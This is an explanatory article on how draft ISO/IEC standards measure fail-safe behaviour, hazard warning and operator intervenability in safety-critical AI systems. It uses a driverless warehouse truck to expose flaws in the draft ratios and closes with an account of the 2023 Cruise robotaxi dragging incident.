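# Measuring fail-safe behaviour, hazard warning and human intervenability in safety-critical AI systems

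## What are fail-safe behaviour, hazard warning and intervenability?

A safety-critical AI system is one that can injure people, damage property or harm the environment if it fails, such as software that steers a car or sets the dose on an infusion pump. Even carefully built systems sometimes fail, so much of safety work concerns the seconds after a failure. Fail-safe behaviour means that when something goes wrong, the system puts itself in a safe state without waiting for a person. A hazard warning is a signal of unacceptable risk that comes early enough for people or other controls to react. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm or hazard.

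Here, a hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, damage or environmental harm, even if no harm occurs. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A vehicle that has stopped across a fire exit is not in a safe state, because it could keep people from escaping a fire.

### One incident in a warehouse

In an invented example, a driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse at 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A camera on its front feeds a person detector, a machine-learned model that marks people in the image. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the camera and the detector during operation, can sound a horn, send an alert or apply the brakes. A supervisor in an office at the far end of the building follows the truck on a screen and can stop it by radio. Once the brakes are on, the truck stops in one second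 and one metre.

A worker is kneeling at a bottom shelf 12 metres ahead of the truck. Low sun through the loading door washes out the image, and the detector stops marking the worker. If no person or system reacts, the truck will hit the worker 6 seconds later. This interval is called the time to harm. The truck needs one metre to stop, so the brakes must come on within 5.5 seconds.

After half a second, the monitor detects that the picture is overexposed. If its designers let it apply the brakes, the truck stops about 10 metres short of the worker, which is fail-safe behaviour. They may not have, because warehouse managers dislike trucks that stop whenever sunlight hits the camera. The monitor can then still sound the horn and alert the supervisor, which is a hazard warning with a lead time of 5.5 seconds before the collision. The supervisor can use only the first 5 of those seconds, because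 after that the truck is too close to the worker to stop in time. Intervenability is whether the supervisor can look up, understand the situation and get a stop command to the truck over the radio link within those 5 seconds.

A truck designed with all three protections can lose them all at once, because they are not fully independent. The automatic stop and the horn rely on the same monitor, so if it fails to detect the glare, neither activates. The supervisor then has only the video to go on, and it comes from the camera that the glare has blinded.

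### Safety in the ISO product model

The standard definitions come from ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards. Their series of documents on software quality is called SQuaRE, for "Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation". Its central document is a product quality model, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 25010. It divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has its own subcharacteristics.

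The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 added safety as a heading, which the 2011 edition lacked. The software-architecture project arc42 had publicly complained about the gap, and welcomed the addition with a "yeah, great!" in its *iso 25010 update 2023*. The companion document on measurement, ISO/IEC 25023, *Systems and software engineering* (2026), is still a draft. It defines safety as the capability of a product, under defined conditions, to avoid a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Safety has five parts.

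| Part of safety | What the product must be able to do | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Keep its operation inside safe limits when it meets an operational hazard | Slows to a crawl where aisles cross |
| Risk identification | Recognise a course of events that could put people, property or the environment at unacceptable risk | Registers that its path leads to the kneeling worker |
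| Fail safe | Switch by itself to a safe operating mode, or go back to a safe condition, when a failure occurs | Brakes when the camera goes blind |
| Hazard warning | Warn of unacceptable risk soon enough for operations or internal controls to react and stay safe | Sounds the horn and alerts the supervisor |
| Safe integration | Stay safe during and after its connection to other components | Still brakes on time after the warehouse installs new fleet software |

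"Fail safe" and "hazard warning" are defined more broadly here than in everyday usage. A system can fail safe by entering a safe operating mode as well as by stopping, so a truck that continues at a tenth of its speed might qualify. A hazard warning can go to "internal controls" without reaching a human, so a message from the monitor to the brake controller counts. That message is also the first step of the automatic stop, so an assessor who credits it as both a hazard warning and fail-safe behaviour counts one mechanism twice.

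### Intervenability in the AI model

ISO/IEC 25059, which extends the product model to AI systems, adds a person's ability to step in, which none of the five parts provides. Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), defines intervenability as the "degree to which an operator can intervene in an AI system's functioning" in time to prevent harm or hazard. According to the explanatory clause, the key is to enable "state observation" and a transition from an unsafe state to a safe one. The operator therefore needs to be able to see what the system is doing and change it. An operator with a stop button and a frozen video picture can do only the second. The clause does not define "safe state", and it ties the extent of intervenability to the scenarios in which people use the system, so a supervisor who can intervene well enough in a wide, slow aisle may not be able to in a narrow,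 fast one.

ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), a draft second edition, adds terms for the mechanics of control. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone or something can apply control, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. "Engagement of control" is the process by which a controller takes over a set of control points, which may include confirming the transfer. In the warehouse, the supervisor is a controller, and so is any fleet program with authority to halt trucks. The radio stop command and the red button on the truck's side are control points.

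ISO/IEC 25059 places intervenability under security, alongside confidentiality and resistance to attack, rather than under safety. This is odd because draft 25023 describes security as protecting information and data and defending against malicious actors, while the definition of intervenability doesn't mention attackers. Security is relevant, since an intruder could lock the supervisor out or gain control of the stop command, but the definition doesn't depend on this. In practice, an assessor who works only through the safety heading may check the truck's automatic stop and horn but miss the supervisor's button.

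The two editions of ISO/IEC 25059 also differ on whether they include safety. ISO and IEC published the first edition in June 2023, five months before the revised product model, and based it on the 2011 model. It therefore has no safety characteristic, and so no fail safe or hazard warning, though it does include intervenability. The draft second edition follows the 2023 model and lists safety, with all five parts, in its main table. Safety is only inherited, since readers are to interpret every unmodified characteristic according to 25010, and the draft has no clause on what failing safe might mean for a learned model in particular.

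The draft is not yet in force. ISO members voted on it from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026, its status page, ISO's *Software engineering*, listed it at stage 40.60, the close of that vote, and ISO's list of AI standards marked the 2023 edition for revision. A September snapshot of arc42's reference page *ISO/IEC 25059* calls the text a final draft. ISO may have taken that step over the summer, but its June pages do not show it. The European version is planned for July 2027. The voted text still needs some tidying, since its definition of "control" carries a note about social sustainability, evidently copied by mistake from the entry above.

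### Neighbouring terms

Fail-safe behaviour is easy to confuse with fault tolerance, the capability to operate as intended despite hardware or software faults. If the truck had a second camera, shaded from the door, fault tolerance would mean that this camera takes over when the front one washes out, and the pallet still arrives on schedule. Fail-safe behaviour begins when neither camera gives a usable image, and the truck gives up the delivery to stay safe.

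Robustness, which ISO and IEC added for AI systems, is the degree to which a system maintains its level of functional correctness under any circumstances, including unfamiliar, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs. A robust detector would find the kneeling worker despite the sun. But a robustness score does not measure how the truck behaves when the detector misses someone, and a truck with a mediocre detector may well be safer if it stops whenever there is doubt. The definition of functional correctness in 25059 includes a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", which is most of the argument for having a safeguard in case the detector fails.

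A learned detector can fail to detect a person even when every component works as its engineers built it. ISO/IEC 25023 describes a malfunction as the inability of a functional unit to perform its required function under specified conditions. By that description, missing the worker is a malfunction and the truck should go to a safe state, but it may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.

Hazard warning differs from transparency in that a warning must arrive in time to prevent harm. Transparency is the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about an AI system, such as its design choices, training data, test results and logs. A data sheet that lists poor detection of kneeling people in strong backlight is transparent, and it might lead the warehouse to hang a blind over the loading door, but it does not warn the worker in the aisle. Hazard warning also differs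 from fault reporting. Draft 25023 treats how quickly a product reports a fault as a matter of fault tolerance. A dead camera on a parked truck is a fault but endangers nobody, whereas the truck in the sun was a hazard before any component had reported anything.

Intervenability and user controllability are harder to distinguish. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time, for any purpose. A picker who sends the truck down another aisle because of a spilled box is using user controllability, while a supervisor who stops the truck before it reaches the worker is using intervenability. The definitions differ in who acts (a user or an operator) and why, but the text around them makes the distinction less clear. Both editions explain user controllability in terms of unexpected behaviour with negative consequences, which sounds much like intervenability.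 For user controllability, the draft also now refers readers to the same controllability clause in ISO's AI vocabulary that the first edition cited for intervenability. It is safer to distinguish the two by purpose and treat intervention to prevent harm as a matter of intervenability.

Operability is how easy a product is to operate and control, so it depends largely on the user interface. If the supervisor has a well-designed screen but a radio link with a six-second delay, the truck is pleasant to operate, but nobody can stop it in time. A crude button wired straight to the brakes is less pleasant to use but lets the supervisor stop the truck in time.

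Intervenability has other meanings outside the standards. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reserves the word for a temporary and exceptional change after which the AI takes over again. His example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of preschoolers has passed. His definition excludes an emergency stop that ends the process, which is one of the clearest cases of intervenability under ISO/IEC 25059 if it works in time. Herrmann also applies the term to decisions that involve no machinery, such as a warehouse system's order for new stock that a clerk can veto or change. His sense suits the design of everyday work with AI, but the narrower ISO sense is the relevant one for a truck and a kneeling worker. In data protection, intervenability means that people can get data about themselves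 corrected or erased.

### How a quality becomes a number

Words like "degree" and "capability" invite measurement, and draft 25023 contains the recipe. The evaluator starts from a characteristic and one of its subcharacteristics, for example functional suitability and, within it, functional correctness. Next comes a property of the product that somebody can actually observe, such as whether the person detector labels a given image correctly. A measurement method turns the property into a count: run 100 test images and tally the errors. ISO and IEC call such a count a quality measure element. A formula, the "measurement function", then combines the elements into the quality measure. Here it is

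$$X = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$$

where A is the number of test cases the detector got wrong and B the number it faced. With 10 errors in 100 images, X is 0.9, which happens to be the draft's own example for an object-recognition function.

Most of the measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best value. Those for fail safe and hazard warning do too, as fractions of counted scenarios or warnings. The draft classes both as behavioural, so the evaluator has to run the product rather than rely on the design documents. Intervenability has no measure in 25023 because it belongs to the AI extension, not the general model. A planned standard, 25058, is meant to fill that gap with measures for the AI quality models. ISO's project page, *Systems and software engineering*, lists it as a working-group draft.

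The draft sets no pass marks. The acceptable value depends on the kind of product, the integrity level and the needs of its users, so 0.9 may be fine for sorting parcels but far too low for detecting people. The draft also warns that every value depends on the quality and extent of the testing behind it. Someone has to decide what B includes before anyone counts A. The truck can score 1.0 and still hit a worker kneeling in low sun if B did not include that case.

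## What do the draft ISO measures count, and what do they miss?

The January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023 contains eleven safety measures: four for operational constraint, four for risk identification, and one each for fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. So only one ratio measures whether the truck stops by itself when something breaks, and only one measures whether it warns in time. Both ratios have problems. An evaluator who follows the wording of the fail-safe ratio can give the safer of two trucks the lower score.

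Most of the measures count hazards or risk scenarios. A risk scenario describes a course of events in which harm could occur, such as "low sun washes out the image while a worker kneels in the truck's path", and evaluators use it as a test case. An annex to the draft grades each measure. "Highly recommended" means evaluators should always use it, and "recommended" means they should use it when appropriate.

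| Measure | What the evaluator calculates | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint, SOp-1-G | Internal safety hazards in which the product stayed within its safety parameters ÷ internal safety hazards tested | Highly recommended |
| Operational constraint, SOp-2-G | The same ratio for operational safety hazards | Recommended |
| Operational constraint, SOp-3-G | Potential hazards addressed ÷ potential hazards in the operational domain | Highly recommended |
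| Operational constraint, SOp-4-G | 1 − (scenarios in which the product failed to treat an addressed hazard ÷ scenarios for identified hazards) | Recommended |
| Risk identification, SRi-1-G | Risk scenarios that became test cases ÷ specified risk scenarios | Highly recommended |
| Risk identification, SRi-2-G | 1 − (risk scenarios the product failed to handle ÷ specified risk scenarios) | Recommended |
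| Risk identification, SRi-3-G | Level of risk in one scenario, from the impact and likelihood of each risk in it | Recommended |
| Risk identification, SRi-4-G | Highest level of risk across all scenarios | Recommended |
| Fail safe, SFa-1-G | Risk scenarios with a malfunction and an automatic move to a safe mode ÷ specified risk scenarios | Recommended |
| Hazard warning, SHa-1-G | Warnings given within the safe time frame ÷ warnings expected within it | Highly recommended |
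| Safe integration, SSi-1-G | Safety functions that pass their tests in the integrated system ÷ all the product's safety functions | Recommended |

Two of the highly recommended measures mostly count paperwork. SOp-3-G counts a hazard as "addressed" once engineers have identified it in the hazard analysis and mitigated it in the requirements and design, so a truck could score 1.0 before it is built. Risk identification should be an ability of the product, but the SRi-1-G formula counts how many scenarios the testers turned into test cases. If they specify 200 scenarios and test all 200, the score is 1.0, even if the truck recognised none of them.

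The integration measure does assess the truck itself. If the warehouse installs new fleet software and 19 of 20 safety functions still pass, the score is 0.95, whether the function that failed was the reversing beeper or the brakes. Like every other safety measure in the draft, it has no pass mark. The closest thing is a note that the integration score should generally not be zero, because zero means "there are system problems".

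Under the grades, evaluators should always measure warnings but measure fail-safe behaviour only when appropriate. This is odd, because it is hard to think of a driverless truck for which measuring it would be inappropriate. Another annex applies the warning ratio during both testing and operation, but the fail-safe ratio only during operation. Followed literally, this would mean that the warehouse finds out how safely the truck fails only when it is already driving among workers. It is probably a mistake, since the formula counts specified scenarios, which people prepare for a test.

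### The fail-safe ratio

The draft's name for SFa-1-G is "malfunction recoverability", and beside it stands a question: can the product automatically move to a safe mode in case of malfunction? The formula is

$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

where A is the number of risk scenarios in which a malfunction occurs and the product goes to a safe mode by itself, and B is the number of specified risk scenarios.

Suppose the evaluators specify 200 scenarios for the truck. Everything works in 150 of them, and something malfunctions in the other 50. The truck stops safely in 45 of those 50. By the wording of the formula, X is 45/200 = 0.225, which is very low even though the truck handled most malfunctions safely. Dividing by the number of malfunctions instead gives 45/50 = 0.90, which comes much closer to answering the measure's question.

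Now the manufacturer fits a better camera and detector. The new truck malfunctions in only 10 of the 200 scenarios and stops safely in all 10. It is clearly the better truck, but its literal score is 10/200 = 0.05. A can never be larger than the number of scenarios with a malfunction, so the score can never be higher than the truck's malfunction rate. A truck can reach 1.0, which should be the best possible result, only if it malfunctions in every scenario.

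The drafters may have meant B to include only the scenarios with a malfunction, as the measure's name and the question beside it suggest. But they state narrower denominators explicitly in other measures. SOp-2-G divides by the number of hazards tested, and the warning ratio divides by the number of warnings expected. Also, according to a general note, the value of B comes from requirements or standards, which exist before the test, when nobody knows in which scenarios a learned detector will fail.

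A more promising fix is to specify only scenarios that force a malfunction, for instance by unplugging the camera. The SQuaRE series already has a method of this kind for information systems. *Evaluation module for recoverability* (ISO/IEC 25045; ISO/IEC, 2010) has evaluators inject disturbances based on common operational faults and assess how well the system detects, analyses and resolves each one without human help. If all 50 scenarios force a malfunction, B is 50 on any reading and the difficulty disappears. This works for unplugged cameras but less well for learned detectors, because glare that causes one version to fail may not affect the next. Suppose the evaluators collect 50 scenes in which the old detector missed a person. After retraining, the detector misses a person in only 10 of them, and the truck stops safely in all 10. The score is 10/50 = 0.20, so the original problem returns.

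Another possible repair is to count failures and subtract their share from 1, as SOp-4-G and SRi-2-G do in the draft. The original truck malfunctioned without a safe stop in 5 of 200 scenarios, so it would score 1 − 5/200 = 0.975, and the better truck would score 1.0. This ranks the two trucks correctly, but the score no longer measures fail-safe behaviour. A truck with no automatic stop, but with cameras so good that it malfunctions in only 2 scenarios, would score 0.99 and beat the original truck, which stops itself in 45 of its 50 malfunctions.

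| Truck | Malfunctions in 200 scenarios | Safe stops | Safe stops ÷ all scenarios | Safe stops ÷ malfunctions | 1 − (unsafe outcomes ÷ all scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 45 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Better camera and detector | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No automatic stop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Original with 40 harmless malfunctions fixed | 10 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.975 |

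Dividing by malfunctions is the best of these options, and an academic proposal uses the same denominator. Zhao (2026), in *On the Factors in Quantum Software Quality*, defines a "safe-fallback pass rate" as the number of failure scenarios that end in controlled termination, a safe fallback or a specified safe state, divided by the number tested. Evaluators also have to specify the safe state, the fallback policy and the failure triggers, none of which SFa-1-G requires. Zhao proposes the metric for quantum software, as a candidate for others to try out, but the formula would suit the truck.

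It still has a weakness, which the last row of the table illustrates. Here the engineers have fixed 40 malfunctions, all of them ones in which the truck used to stop safely anyway. The 5 dangerous malfunctions remain. The ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although the truck is no more dangerous than before. It therefore needs the malfunction rate beside it:

$$P(\text{unsafe outcome}) = P(\text{malfunction}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{safe stop} \mid \text{malfunction})\bigr)$$

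For the original truck this is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, and for the repaired one 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. With both factors, an assessor can tell whether a manufacturer has improved the detector or the safeguard behind it. If a truck has no malfunctions, the ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined, which is better than giving a perfect score to a safeguard that the test never triggered.

None of these versions has a time limit. The formula counts any automatic move to a safe mode as a success, so a truck that stops only after hitting the worker could count, unless the evaluator defines "safe mode" to exclude this. Unnecessary stops don't lower the score either. A truck that brakes in all 200 scenarios still gets full credit for the 50 with a malfunction.

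### The warning ratio

The hazard-warning measure has a time limit and a more sensible denominator. If 80 of the 200 scenarios call for a warning and the truck gives 76 of them on time, then

$$X = \frac{76}{80} = 0.95$$

This is what statisticians call sensitivity, with a deadline added: the share of real hazards for which the warning came soon enough.

Sensitivity alone is easy to maximise. If the manufacturer wires the horn to sound constantly, the truck warns in time in all 80 scenarios that call for a warning and scores 1.0. False alarms don't lower the score because the formula leaves out the 120 scenarios that call for no warning, so an evaluator has to count them separately.

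The numerator is also loosely worded, because it counts "warnings provided" within the time frame without requiring each to be for a different hazard. If the horn and the alert on the supervisor's screen both count, a truck could give two timely warnings in 40 scenarios, none in the other 40, and still score 80/80. Counting the scenarios that had a timely warning, instead of the warnings themselves, would prevent this.

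The evaluator also has to specify the "safe time frame" within which a warning counts. When the glare hid the kneeling worker, the brakes had to come on within 5.5 seconds. Suppose that this deadline applies in all 80 scenarios, and that 76 of the warnings arrive within 4 seconds of the start of the hazard but only 40 within 2 seconds. The truck then scores 0.95 with a 4-second time frame and 0.50 with a 2-second one. But under the longer frame, a supervisor could have as little as 1.5 seconds to stop the truck after a warning that counts, compared with at least 3.5 seconds under the shorter one. The longer frame may be adequate if the warning goes to the brake controller, which can react almost at once. So the score means little unless the evaluator states who or what is supposed to react.

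Even with a well-chosen time frame, a warning that comes a tenth of a second late affects the ratio the same way as one that never comes. The ratio also counts warnings that nobody hears as successes, because it measures only whether the product gives the warning in time.

### Every scenario counts the same

Neither ratio distinguishes between bumping an empty pallet and running over a worker. If the truck fails to stop in 5 of 50 malfunctions, it scores 0.90 (over malfunctions) whichever of the two happens in those 5. The draft does have tools for severity. A note to SRi-3-G suggests a scale from 1, no safety risk, to 7, where "extreme harm cannot be avoided", and SRi-4-G looks for the highest product of probability and impact. ISO/IEC leave both unconnected to the fail-safe and warning ratios, but an evaluator could connect them with a weighted version:

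$$X_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The sums run over the scenarios with a malfunction. The weight $w_i$ represents how bad the outcome could be, and $s_i$ is 1 if the truck reached a safe state and 0 otherwise. If the 45 successes have weight 2 ("slight safety risk") and the 5 failures have weight 6 ("extreme safety risk"), weighting lowers the score from 0.90 to 90/120 = 0.75.

That figure is less meaningful than it looks because the scale only ranks risks, and there is no reason to think an extreme risk is exactly three times as serious as a slight one. With weights of 1 and 100, the same truck would score 0.08. The draft also has a cruder rule that is probably safer. If any risk in a scenario falls in a specified danger zone, evaluators can assign that risk's score to the whole scenario, so that averaging in trivial risks can't hide a fatal one. Zhao notes that checklist and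 coverage scores can likewise be high while an essential item is missing, and recommends reporting critical gaps separately. For the truck, that would mean listing the 5 failures and what could have happened in each.

Frequency can matter even more than severity. A list might include morning glare once, although the sun comes through the loading door on 200 mornings a year. Suppose glare is one of the 5 malfunction scenarios in which the truck fails to stop, and each of the other 49 scenarios happens about once a year. The warehouse can then expect 249 malfunctions a year, of which the truck will handle 45. Its success rate in use is 45/249, or about 0.18, compared with a test score of 0.90. The test score is higher because it counts each scenario once, regardless of how often it occurs.

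The evaluator draws up that list, and an evaluator who works for the manufacturer has an incentive to make it easy. Adding 50 variants of an unplugged camera, one for each aisle, would raise the score from 45/50 to 95/100 without any change to the truck. The draft offers some protection against this. It recommends identifying hazards in advance on the basis of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and finding risk scenarios through a systematic hazard analysis. (Its example of a method is "FEMA", evidently a misprint for FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and with what result.) A list from such an analysis is harder to pad, because each scenario has to correspond to an identified hazard.

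SOp-3-G misses hazards that nobody has found. It divides by the "potential hazards in the operational domain", but evaluators can only count the hazards they know. A team that thinks of 40 hazards and addresses all 40 scores 1.0, while a team that thinks of 100 and addresses 90 scores 0.90. Zhao's "hazard mitigation coverage" has the same structure, but its denominator is explicitly the identified hazards, and evaluators must state how they identified them and classified their severity. This lets readers notice when a list is short, although a short list still makes a high score easier to get.

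### A baseline that evaluators may change

ISO/IEC present the measures as a starting point, which answers part of this criticism. Clause 5.1 recommends the generic measures, including all eleven for safety, as a baseline set. Evaluators may adapt or exclude them "with appropriate justification", and may also define their own. The draft shows how to change a denominator, using a reliability measure as an example. An evaluator can therefore replace "specified risk scenarios" with "specified risk scenarios that led to a malfunction", explain why in a sentence, and still conform. A note also refers readers to other committees' standards for measuring safety specifically, so it would be unfair to expect these eleven formulas to prove by themselves that a truck is safe.

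The freedom to adapt measures makes scores hard to compare. If a truck is tested on 200 scenarios, malfunctions in 50 and stops safely in 45 of those, one laboratory could report 0.225 (45/200), another could report 0.90 (45/50), and a third could omit the ratio. All three would conform. Clause 5.1 requires a rationale for a changed measure but not the counts behind the score, although these would fit on one line and let buyers calculate whichever ratio they prefer. Permission to adapt is also a poor defence of the default fail-safe ratio. Adaptation makes sense when a default works for most products, but this one penalises any product for malfunctioning less often, so the standard itself should be corrected.

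There may still be time to change the ISO/IEC (2026) draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, took public comments on it until 8 June 2026. That month ISO/IEC listed the text under a new number, 25000-23, with voting closed. In October the British standards body, BSI, still listed ISO/IEC 25000-23 as a draft, along with an unexplained "25000-23.2". In ISO's numbering, a suffix like ".2" usually marks a second version of a draft that has gone back to a vote. If that happened here, the formulas may already have changed.

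### Measures for AI systems in particular

*Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (TS 25058; ISO/IEC, 2024), published in January 2024, gives no exact measurements or thresholds, on the grounds that these vary with each system. For many characteristics it refers evaluators to the 2016 edition of 25023, which predates the safety heading. It has a clause on intervenability but none on fail safe or hazard warning. Some of its general advice would still improve a scenario list. It recommends test data that represent actual operating conditions, and field trials when those conditions may differ from the test environment. Either could have shown how often the sun comes through the loading door.

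The planned second edition should supply the missing measures for intervenability and other AI characteristics. In the proposal, first numbered 25900, ISO/IEC explain that the existing measures for ordinary software "may not always be directly applicable" to AI systems. They also call the technical content "sufficiently stable and well-understood" for a full international standard, whereas the 2024 guide was only a technical specification. That seems optimistic, because the series did not yet have these measures. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the project at stage 20.00, the registration of new work. The new edition may not fix the fail-safe ratio either. The draft AI quality model takes fail safe unchanged from the general model, so the new edition could refer back to 25023 for its measure, as the 2024 guide does for other characteristics.

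*Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between January 2020 and January 2026. Thirteen focused mainly on the limits of existing quality models, but only five contributed metrics and two contributed tools. One of the studies, by Kelly and colleagues, extends ISO/IEC 25059 for safety-critical systems with 35 additional sub-attributes for safety and data quality. Another, by Guo and colleagues, provides metrics for the characteristics that distinguish ISO/IEC 25059 from the older product model, including intervenability. Hamdani and colleagues consider the research on quality models largely conceptual, and found that most of its case studies took place in simulated environments rather than in industry.

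Existing measurement work tends to address the easier question of whether a model gives the right answer. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes 25059 as still too high-level to apply in industry without concrete metrics and thresholds, and addresses only one sub-characteristic, functional correctness. Earlier work by Oviedo and colleagues also measures functional correctness, by checking whether a success rate reaches a threshold fixed in advance. This is fairly simple for the truck's detector, because a label on an image is either right or wrong. A fail-safe score also needs a definition of a safe outcome and a way to make the system fail.

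Intervenability is even harder to measure because the result depends on a person as well as a machine. Herrmann acknowledges that it is difficult to investigate empirically whether a given form of intervenability is appropriate. His criterion is that the benefits of an intervention must outweigh the effort it takes. Expressing that as a number would require measuring benefits and effort in the same unit.

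The most ambitious attempt outside ISO to grade fail-safe behaviour is the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7009), which the engineering association IEEE (2024) published in July. It covers procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong", and for improving a system that does badly. Read literally, the ISO ratio gives a truck a better score for malfunctioning more often. A graded scale can avoid this, but assessors have to agree on what separates a weak system from a strong one.

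## Which state is safe when an AI system fails?

Suppose the warehouse truck loses its camera and brakes to a halt across a fire exit. It passes if the test plan defines the safe state as "stopped", but fails if the definition is "stopped, with all exits clear". A fail-safe score is therefore meaningful only if the test plan specifies which state counts as safe in which situations.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification also called TS 8200, treats whether a system is safe and whether it does what its designers specified as separate questions. Its only example is a credit-scoring system that wrongly predicts that an applicant won't repay, and so blocks the loan. The system has failed, but that doesn't put it in an unsafe state. With the truck, it is easy to find cases where it is working and safe, working and unsafe, failed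 and safe, or failed and unsafe.

| | Operates as specified | Fails to operate as specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Carries a pallet down an empty aisle | Stands in its parking bay with a dead camera and ignores a delivery order |
| **Unsafe** | Brakes as soon as the camera goes blind, as its designers intended, and blocks the fire exit | Drives on towards the kneeling worker, whom the detector has missed |

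The truck at the fire exit is the difficult case because the mistake is in the specification, so testers who compare the truck's behaviour with the specification will pass it.

Taken literally, the ISO/IEC definition of a safe state excludes almost every stop, because it allows no unwanted consequences and even a harmless stop delays a pallet. ISO/IEC also classes uncertain states as unsafe. If nobody can tell whether a person is lying under the truck, the truck is in an unsafe state even if no one is there. A system that can't receive or carry out instructions is also in an unsafe state, so a truck whose radio has failed is "out of control" even when it is standing still in an empty aisle.

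The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. This is more accurate than calling the state safe, because some risk remains, but the term does not specify how much.

### Stopping, slowing down and carrying on

If low sun washes out a truck's camera, the truck could stop, creep forward relying on a touch-sensitive bumper, or switch to a second camera. Stopping needs the fewest working parts. Creeping is safe only if the bumper can stop the truck before it hurts anyone. Switching helps only if the cause of the first failure doesn't also affect the second camera, so a camera facing the same low sun is a poor backup.

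Even "stop" can mean different things under IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines. Its three stop categories, summarised in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine).

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, so the machine stops without control.
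- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and cuts it once the machine is at a standstill.
- Category 2 also brakes under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

According to a JVL motor manual, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override every other function. A category 0 stop would work even if the truck's control software had crashed, provided that the brakes close automatically when power is lost. But the sudden halt could throw a tall load onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A category 1 stop is gentler, but something has to control the brakes for another second. A category 2 stop leaves the truck ready to resume work, so a single wrong command can set it moving again.

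Cutting the power is a poor idea for a two-legged robot, which stays upright only while its motors correct its balance. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the robot falls, perhaps onto the worker who pressed the button. A category 1 stop could let it kneel before the power is cut, but kneeling takes time and relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed.

The safe state for a failing ventilator depends on the patient as well as the machine. A ventilator breathes for the patient, so switching it off can be fatal. It has to keep running, if necessary on a battery or with simpler settings, and sound an alarm. If it can't keep running, the next best state is for its valves to let the patient draw in room air. This may be enough for someone who is waking up from an operation, but not for someone who can't breathe unaided.

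An aircraft cannot stop safely until it has landed. If its automation fails, a backup system or a pilot has to keep it flying until it reaches a runway.

### Minimal risk manoeuvres

A car can stop almost anywhere, but a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard to its passengers and to the people driving towards it. Developers of automated cars therefore plan several minimal risk manoeuvres, the movements that bring a car to a minimal risk condition. In documents filed with California's utilities regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) ranked five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car has left.

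| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless hidden malfunction | Work until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| DS3 | A malfunction that puts its driving ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
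| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its own lane |

All three responses described for the truck appear here: reduced function (DS2), a backup (DS4) and a plain stop (DS5). The order makes sense for breakdowns, because a car that can leave the traffic usually should. But the order is based on what the car can do, and the car's surroundings can reverse it. If someone is lying under the car, stopping as in DS5 is much safer than pulling over as in DS3.

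### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street against the signal, throwing her into the next lane in front of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reconstructed the collision from the car's data. The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

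The software then had to choose between making an emergency stop and pulling over into the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the relevant lidars (laser sensors that measure distance) detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact instead of a frontal one and chose to pull over.

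| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts, because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, which triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

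The car dragged her for those 20 feet, at up to 12 kilometres per hour. The wheel-speed mismatch ended the manoeuvre. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as a person.

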